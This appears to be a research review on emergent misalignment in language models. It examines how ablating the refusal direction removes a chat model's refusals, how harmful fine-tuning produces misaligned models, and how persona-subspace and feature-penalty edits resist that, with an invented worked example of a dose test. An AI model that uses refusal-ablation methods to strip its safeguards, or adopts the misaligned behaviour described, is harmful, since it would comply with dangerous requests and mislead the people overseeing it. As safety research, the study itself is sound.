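Suppose refusal words carry 3 times the weight of compliance words before a feed-forward block and 12 times the weight after it. The evidence for refusal, which is the natural log of this ratio, rises from 1.10 to 2.48, so the block has added 1.39 (the figures are rounded). Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts from the average change on harmful ones leaves the part of the block's effect that responds to harm.

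This harm-specific writing by feed-forward blocks, summed over the layers, increased after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also shifted towards the later layers, with the last quarter of layers contributing a median of 23% of the positive writing in base models and 64% in chat models. Post-training seems to strengthen the link from recognising harm to refusing more than it improves recognition.

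Six reasoning models wrote only a weak refusal signal during the chain of thought and a much stronger one as the answer began, while harmfulness could be decoded throughout. This is another reason to doubt that a direction averaged over a chain of thought isolates refusal.

A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information. Frank's classifiers perfectly separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 controls, but they did equally well at separating food from technology, and even at learning randomly shuffled labels. With thousands of activations and only 48 prompts, some combination of them will fit almost any labels. Accuracy on topics left out of training is more informative, and the best results on that test ranged from 94% to 100% across eight models. In the reasoning models that Weng and colleagues studied, classifiers trained on shuffled labels stayed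 near chance, so the harm signal in those models is probably real.

How clearly the harm and refusal directions separate varies by model and layer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the change in activations during refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions are well separated only in certain layers, with the widest gap in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers would therefore need to check whether an ablated model still recognises harm.

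If it does, ablation could help distinguish the two explanations of susceptibility from the start of the report. One is that better models become more misaligned because they pick up the harmful intent behind their training data, in which case removing refusal should change little. The other is that fine-tuning erases safety behaviour, in which case there should be less left to erase in a model that has already lost its refusals.

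### An ablated chat model is not a base model

Du and colleagues tested whether refusal directions transfer between models built on Llama 3.1 8B. They took a direction each from the base model, the chat model and a separate instruction-tuned model with the same base. They then used each direction to edit the chat model, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The table shows how often the chat model refused, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

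| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Removing the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the chat model. It had little effect in the base model either, cutting refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. A base model refuses so rarely that the difference between its average activations may mostly reflect the topics of the requests. However, Du and colleagues found that the chat model's direction works in the base model.

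A refusal direction can work better in another model than in the one it came from. Removing the instruction-tuned model's direction from that model lowered its refusal rate only from 99% to 79%, but removing the same direction from the chat model lowered its rate to 36%.

If researchers combined ablation with weight mixing by removing one fixed direction from mixtures at several values of λ, the edit could be strong in mixtures near the chat model and weak in those near the base model, or the reverse. Finding a new direction for each mixture would avoid that problem, but then each mixture would receive a different edit.

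Increasing k also differs from lowering λ. With its own refusal direction removed, the chat model refused 1% of harmful requests, while the unedited base model refused 21%. Full ablation therefore made the chat model refuse less often than it did before any alignment training, though it should keep most other effects of post-training. Weaker safety training would be unlikely to produce such a model, so ablation does badly on the condition that edited models resemble trained ones.

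### Refusal and the rest of alignment

A model that no longer refuses may keep its other values. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tests this in OLMo-3 with 48 multiple-choice moral scenarios. The model's scores with and without the refusal direction were 0.73 and 0.75, a difference of one scenario. Only about a tenth of the direction's length lay within the set of directions that the study associates with moral concepts.

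This result is encouraging, but with 48 scenarios the standard error is about 6 points, so there could still be a moderate change. Choosing the best of several fixed answers may also be easier than acting on that judgment. An ablated model could correctly judge that blackmail is wrong and still write a blackmail letter when a user asks for one.

Other results suggest that removing the refusal direction affects more than refusal. In the original experiments, TruthfulQA scores fell and the ablated models explained their own answers differently. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports that abliteration, a nickname for refusal removal, had unintended effects on how models from several families tend to make decisions. Lowet and Kurzeja made the opposite edit, adding a refusal direction, and their model became less willing to encourage delusions or give in to users.

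Refusals can also disappear while the policy behind them stays the same. Frank found that refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero across three generations of one model family, while the answers increasingly followed the official narrative. The newest generation would look the least censored if judged only by its refusal rate. Similarly, an ablated model might answer every harmful request but leave out the dangerous details, so researchers should read the answers as well as count refusals.

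Ablation is best suited to the narrow question of whether refusal itself makes a model easier or harder to misalign. If a chat model and its ablated copy became equally misaligned after the same fine-tuning, refusal would probably not be the part of alignment that matters, though honesty or concern for users still could be. If they differed, researchers would need to test copies with other directions removed before attributing the difference to refusal. Removing a persona direction (one linked to the character a model adopts) during fine-tuning instead tests whether the misalignment depends on that direction.

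The form of the edit matters in such an experiment too, because fine-tuning can rebuild the refusal component if researchers removed it once from the weights. The two copies might then grow more alike during training. Researchers can prevent the rebuilding by removing the component from the activations throughout training, but the ablated copy would then have to learn the new data without a direction that the other copy could use.

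## Fine-tuning altered models to test their susceptibility to misalignment

To test susceptibility fully, researchers would create versions of one model with different levels of alignment, give each the same harmful fine-tuning, and compare how misaligned they become. No published study appears to have done this with mixtures of base and chat weights, or with models whose refusal direction was removed before the fine-tuning. Researchers have, however, fine-tuned models whose alignment differs for other reasons, and have edited models during harmful fine-tuning. Both kinds of experiment help show what the full test would have to control.

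### Models that differ in alignment for other reasons

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a safety-trained version of GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version, which was trained on data without refusals and then rewarded for answering every request. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, both versions were about equally misaligned. Betley and colleagues, however, cite the same work as evidence that helpful-only models become more misaligned. On either reading, safety training didn't make the model easier to misalign.

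This is close to comparing two levels of the same treatment, but rewarding a model for answering everything teaches it a new habit as well as leaving out an old one. The helpful-only version also scored 7% on misalignment before any harmful fine-tuning, so if both versions ended with the same score, its score had changed slightly less.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varies alignment earlier, by changing the text about AI that a model sees in pretraining. All four of its models, including those that started with much lower misalignment rates, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Starting out better aligned gave no obvious protection, though the models could still have differed in how misaligned they became.

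Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using the same plain-text format for both. Over four training runs, the chat model gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time and the base model 1.84%. Betley and colleagues had found that the base model was misaligned more often than the chat model in the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B.

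The difference between the chat and base models is too uncertain to support a conclusion. After subtracting the rates for copies trained on secure code, the chat model's rate was 3.31 percentage points (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28) and the base model's was 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78). In one of the four runs, the chat model was misaligned only 0.12% of the time, so the other three must have averaged about 4.5%. The rates are also shares of all answers, including incoherent ones, which lowers the figure for any model that often answers incoherently.

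### Removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked what a model needs internally to become misaligned. The experiment combines an edit, harmful fine-tuning and controls, as a dose test would, but it doesn't vary the dose of alignment.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral system prompt. The model then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the model's activations on the answer came from the description. The main directions of these differences form a persona subspace, a small set of directions that track what kind of character is speaking. The subspaces from four subject areas, including code and sport, overlapped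 657 times as much as random ones would.

Removing a subspace works like removing a single direction:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the directions, which are at right angles to one another and have length 1. Nadaf applied this at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested the models on 83 groups of questions.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
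| Nothing | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Persona subspace, except the part along the assistant direction | 0.0% |
| Random subspace with the same number of directions | 27.5% |

The third row shows a test of whether removing the persona subspace might have worked by disturbing ordinary assistant behaviour, since the subspace overlaps with the direction that represents the model's default assistant character (a cosine similarity of 0.565). Leaving the assistant direction in place made no difference. The edited model's average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so it did not look safe because it was broken.

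The random subspace is a weaker control because, like the random directions in the refusal experiments, it may contain much less of the model's activity. Nadaf did not run a control matched for the amount of activity.

When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). The subspace therefore seems to matter more for developing misalignment than for expressing it, though the later edit may have been less effective.

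The edit also stopped the model from learning its training task. Its score for giving bad advice in the training topic fell from 0.90 to zero. The model could still learn good advice, but the score depends on the same alignment ratings as the main result, so this isn't independent evidence. Nadaf acknowledges that the edit may have removed the ability to play any bad character. If so, the 0% figure means the model never learned to give bad advice, and a dose test could be misleading in the same way. Researchers would need to report both how well each version learned the narrow task and how far the misalignment spread.

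Preventing the weights from changing along the persona subspace had almost no effect (26.6% misaligned, against 26.7% without the restriction). Removing the subspace from the weights once also failed to protect the model. Pushing its activations towards the reckless character by the same small amount still made it favour misaligned answers, and about 97% of the subspace that Nadaf then found in the edited model lay inside the part the edit was meant to clear. Researchers who ablate a starting model should therefore check for the removed component again during fine-tuning.

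The study also weakens the case that models become misaligned by picking up the intent behind their data. On the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. But after training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-4o. A 14-billion-weight model may be too small to show the effect, as the comprehension explanation would predict, or intent may matter less than it seemed.

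### Misalignment can return with longer training

A model that resists harmful fine-tuning may only be slower to change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected 20 features that could make the original model misaligned when strengthened or weakened, and could repair a misaligned model when moved the other way. They then fine-tuned the original model with a penalty on those features:

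loss = task loss + strength × average of Σ max(0, z_tuned − z_original)²

Here z is a feature's activation. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction. So for features whose activation falls as misalignment rises, the two terms in the bracket are swapped.

After one pass of fine-tuning on bad financial advice, the ordinary model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A moderate penalty cut this to 21%. A very strong penalty cut it to 2.8%, but also left 12% of answers incoherent. Across six training topics, an intermediate penalty removed 93% of the misalignment and lowered performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. Unlike Nadaf's edited model, these models had mostly learned the harmful behaviour without generalising it.

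But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same data, misalignment gradually came back, even with strong penalties. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the penalised one, so it did not depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model wrote each word removed the misalignment. They then searched the same layer again and found other features that could steer the model. Penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower, so it had apparently returned through features in that layer that the first penalty didn't cover.

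Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return during a second pass when the persona subspace stayed fully removed. Full removal may be harder to get around than a penalty, or the model may have had no harmful lesson to generalise. A dose test should therefore measure every version at several points in training. If misalignment at λ = 0.5 lags behind misalignment at λ = 1 but later reaches the same level, the dose affects how quickly misalignment develops more than its final level.

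### Different datasets can give opposite results

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for misalignment directions in fine-tuned models. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (−0.04).

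They then removed each direction from the model trained on medical advice. Removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%, which is surprising because the two directions are nearly unrelated. A comparison with random directions would show whether the increase was specific to that direction or whether removing almost any direction would cause it.

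The way researchers apply an edit also matters. Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-weight model. Using random directions instead did not raise it. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt explain the increase as training compensating for the constant push. Nadaf adds only that pushing activations away from a direction is a different operation from removing their component along it.

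These results seem to conflict with Nadaf's finding that different subjects, including code, share one persona subspace, but the two studies measured different things. Nadaf measured how an unmodified model represents reckless speakers, while Li and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had changed models. Misalignment could require a shared structure to start even if the fine-tuned models end up different. The result of a dose test on insecure code alone might therefore not hold for bad advice, so using at least one dataset of each kind would be safer.

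Li and colleagues also found that misalignment is strongest on questions that the model represents as similar to its training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each question and the average training prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. If base and chat weights represent the test questions differently, changing λ could change the score by changing these distances, so the distances need checking at every λ too.

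### Other influences on the measured rate

The choice of training length can produce a result that looks much like an effect of alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code. In one pair of runs, the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant emergent misalignment up to step 8 of 40, while the base version showed none up to step 36. A researcher who stopped both runs at step 20 could have concluded that only the chat model was susceptible, even though both were significantly misaligned by the end.

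Matching models on how much they have learned is better than matching them on the number of training steps, but it isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls. But when Drake and Eberstadt raised the rank of their adapters from 1 to 64, which let the adapters change the weights in more ways, the training loss was lower and misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same insecure code produced almost no misalignment. A fair test would use the same fine-tuning method for every λ and compare the models both at equal steps and at equal training loss.

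Every mixture of a base model and its chat version has the same number of weights, so model size can't vary along the path between them, but it does affect which models are worth testing. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, the 7- and 14-billion-weight models had misalignment rates of about 2% or less, whatever the adapter's rank. With rates that low, every λ would look equally safe. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice is a more sensitive test, since it misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested on it. But reckless medical advice is already close to the harm and safety questions in their benchmark, so less of the effect is surprising generalisation. Misalignment was also more strongly correlated with model size on this data (r = 0.90) than on code.

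The format of the fine-tuning data has a large effect on misalignment, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice. They also rewrote statements of odd tastes as code, so that a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos became the output of a function. Models trained on the code versions were on average 52.5% less misaligned than those trained on the advice versions. This effect could interact with λ, because base models are more likely to keep writing code after training on code.

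The choice of test questions also affects how much misalignment is found. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code when they asked for answers as Python strings, even from models that had seemed unaffected. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment carries over well to new topics but much less to new tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on helpful, harmless answers was almost never misaligned on standard questions. Adding a system prompt about coding made misaligned answers about ten times as common, though they were still only 0.41% of answers.

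*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. This complicates a dose test, because base models answer better after a few worked examples, but the examples make the prompt longer. The prompt should be the same at every λ, and it would be sensible to repeat the test at two or three prompt lengths.

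Differences in answer length between training datasets can make a model look more resistant to misalignment than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model recovered quickly when trained on good advice, and the second round of bad advice then seemed to have no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. Preference training often makes a model's answers longer, so the same short harmful answers could differ more from the usual answers of a model at λ = 1 than from those of a model at λ = 0.5.

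### A worked example of the full test

Suppose researchers prepare four starting models: the base model (λ = 0), an equal mixture (λ = 0.5), the chat model (λ = 1), and a copy of the chat model with its weights shifted in a random direction. The size of the shift equals the distance between the chat model and the equal mixture. The researchers measure refusal and capability before fine-tuning. All figures in this example are invented.

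| Before fine-tuning | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1 with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 10% | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Capability score | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In this example, capability rises over the first half of the path and refusal rises over the second. The model at λ = 0.5 is useful because it has the base model's refusal rate and the chat model's capability. If capability and refusal rose together, no pattern of results could separate their effects. Real capability scores, such as Gemma 3's, change less regularly along the path.

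The researchers then fine-tune one copy of each model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice. Susceptibility is the first copy's misalignment rate minus the second's. The next table shows what they would find, in percentage points, if only one thing affected susceptibility.

| What drives susceptibility | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1 with random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
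| Capability | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Damage from editing | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

If susceptibility depends on alignment, the mixture should behave like the base model, and if it depends on capability, like the chat model. If it depends on damage from the editing, only the mixture and the randomly edited copy should be unusual, because the base and chat models both come from ordinary training.

A steady rise, such as 10, 20, 30 and 30, would be harder to interpret. Alignment and capability might both contribute, or susceptibility might depend on a part of alignment that refusal doesn't capture. Testing more values of λ would help, especially pairs that match on one measure and differ on the other.

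The random edit might also affect the model too little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tolerates random changes much larger than the distance to its base weights, so a random edit of the same size as the mixture's could barely change the model's behavior while the mixture is damaged. A second control could add enough noise to change the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the mixture does.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the base model is misaligned 10% of the time before fine-tuning, 2% after training on good advice and 20% after training on bad advice, while the chat model's rates are 0%, 0% and 15%. If the baseline is the copy trained on good advice, the base model is more susceptible than the chat model (18 points against 15). If the baseline is the original model, the base model is less susceptible (10 points against 15). The results differ because training on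 good advice removed some of the base model's existing misalignment. Researchers should publish all three rates.

They would also need several training runs for each model. If the standard deviation across runs is 8 points, the average of four runs has a standard error of 4, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 5.7. Four runs per model would therefore be enough to detect a gap of 20 points, but not a gap of 5.

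### Incoherent answers near the base end

Models near λ = 0 are the most likely to ramble, repeat the question or answer in code, and the usual way of handling such answers can bias the misalignment rate. In another invented example, researchers ask 50 open-ended questions and 50 simple ones. After fine-tuning, the chat model answers all of them coherently and gives 20 misaligned answers, all to open-ended questions. The base model has the same tendencies but often answers incoherently, mostly on the open-ended questions.

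| Base model after fine-tuning | Open-ended | Simple | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Coherent answers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The base model's rate is 4 out of 50, or 8%, if the researchers discard the incoherent answers, and 4% if they keep those answers and count them as not misaligned. The chat model's rate is 20% either way, so the base model looks much less susceptible even though it isn't.

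Calculating the rate separately for each kind of question solves the problem here. The base model is misaligned in 40% of its coherent answers to open-ended questions and in none of its answers to simple ones, which averages to the correct 20%. This works only if incoherence is unrelated to misalignment within each kind of question. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 4% (if none of the missing answers would have been misaligned) to 54% (if all would have been).

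When Nadaf added the persona subspace to the original model's activations, misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% as the added amount grew. With a still larger amount, the measured rate fell because so many answers had become incoherent. Of the answers that stayed coherent, 87% were misaligned.

The coherence cut-off also matters. Betley and colleagues raised theirs from 50 to 95 out of 100 for base models, to exclude harmless answers that happened to contain insecure code. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a dose test needs to use the same cut-off at every λ and report the share of answers it removes.

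Researchers can avoid some of these problems by not asking the model to write an answer at all. Nadaf's main measure takes a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to the same question, and tracks how much more probable the model finds the first:

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

The margin can be measured even for a model that can't write a coherent answer, and it can detect changes too small to alter what the model writes. But it also changes for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Training on a harmless mixture of data raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 units, almost as much as the 128 units from a harmful mixture of the same size. Judges rated 1% of the first model's answers as misaligned, compared with 27% of the second's. The margin would therefore need the same good-advice control as the written answers, and a check against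 written answers wherever the model can still produce them.
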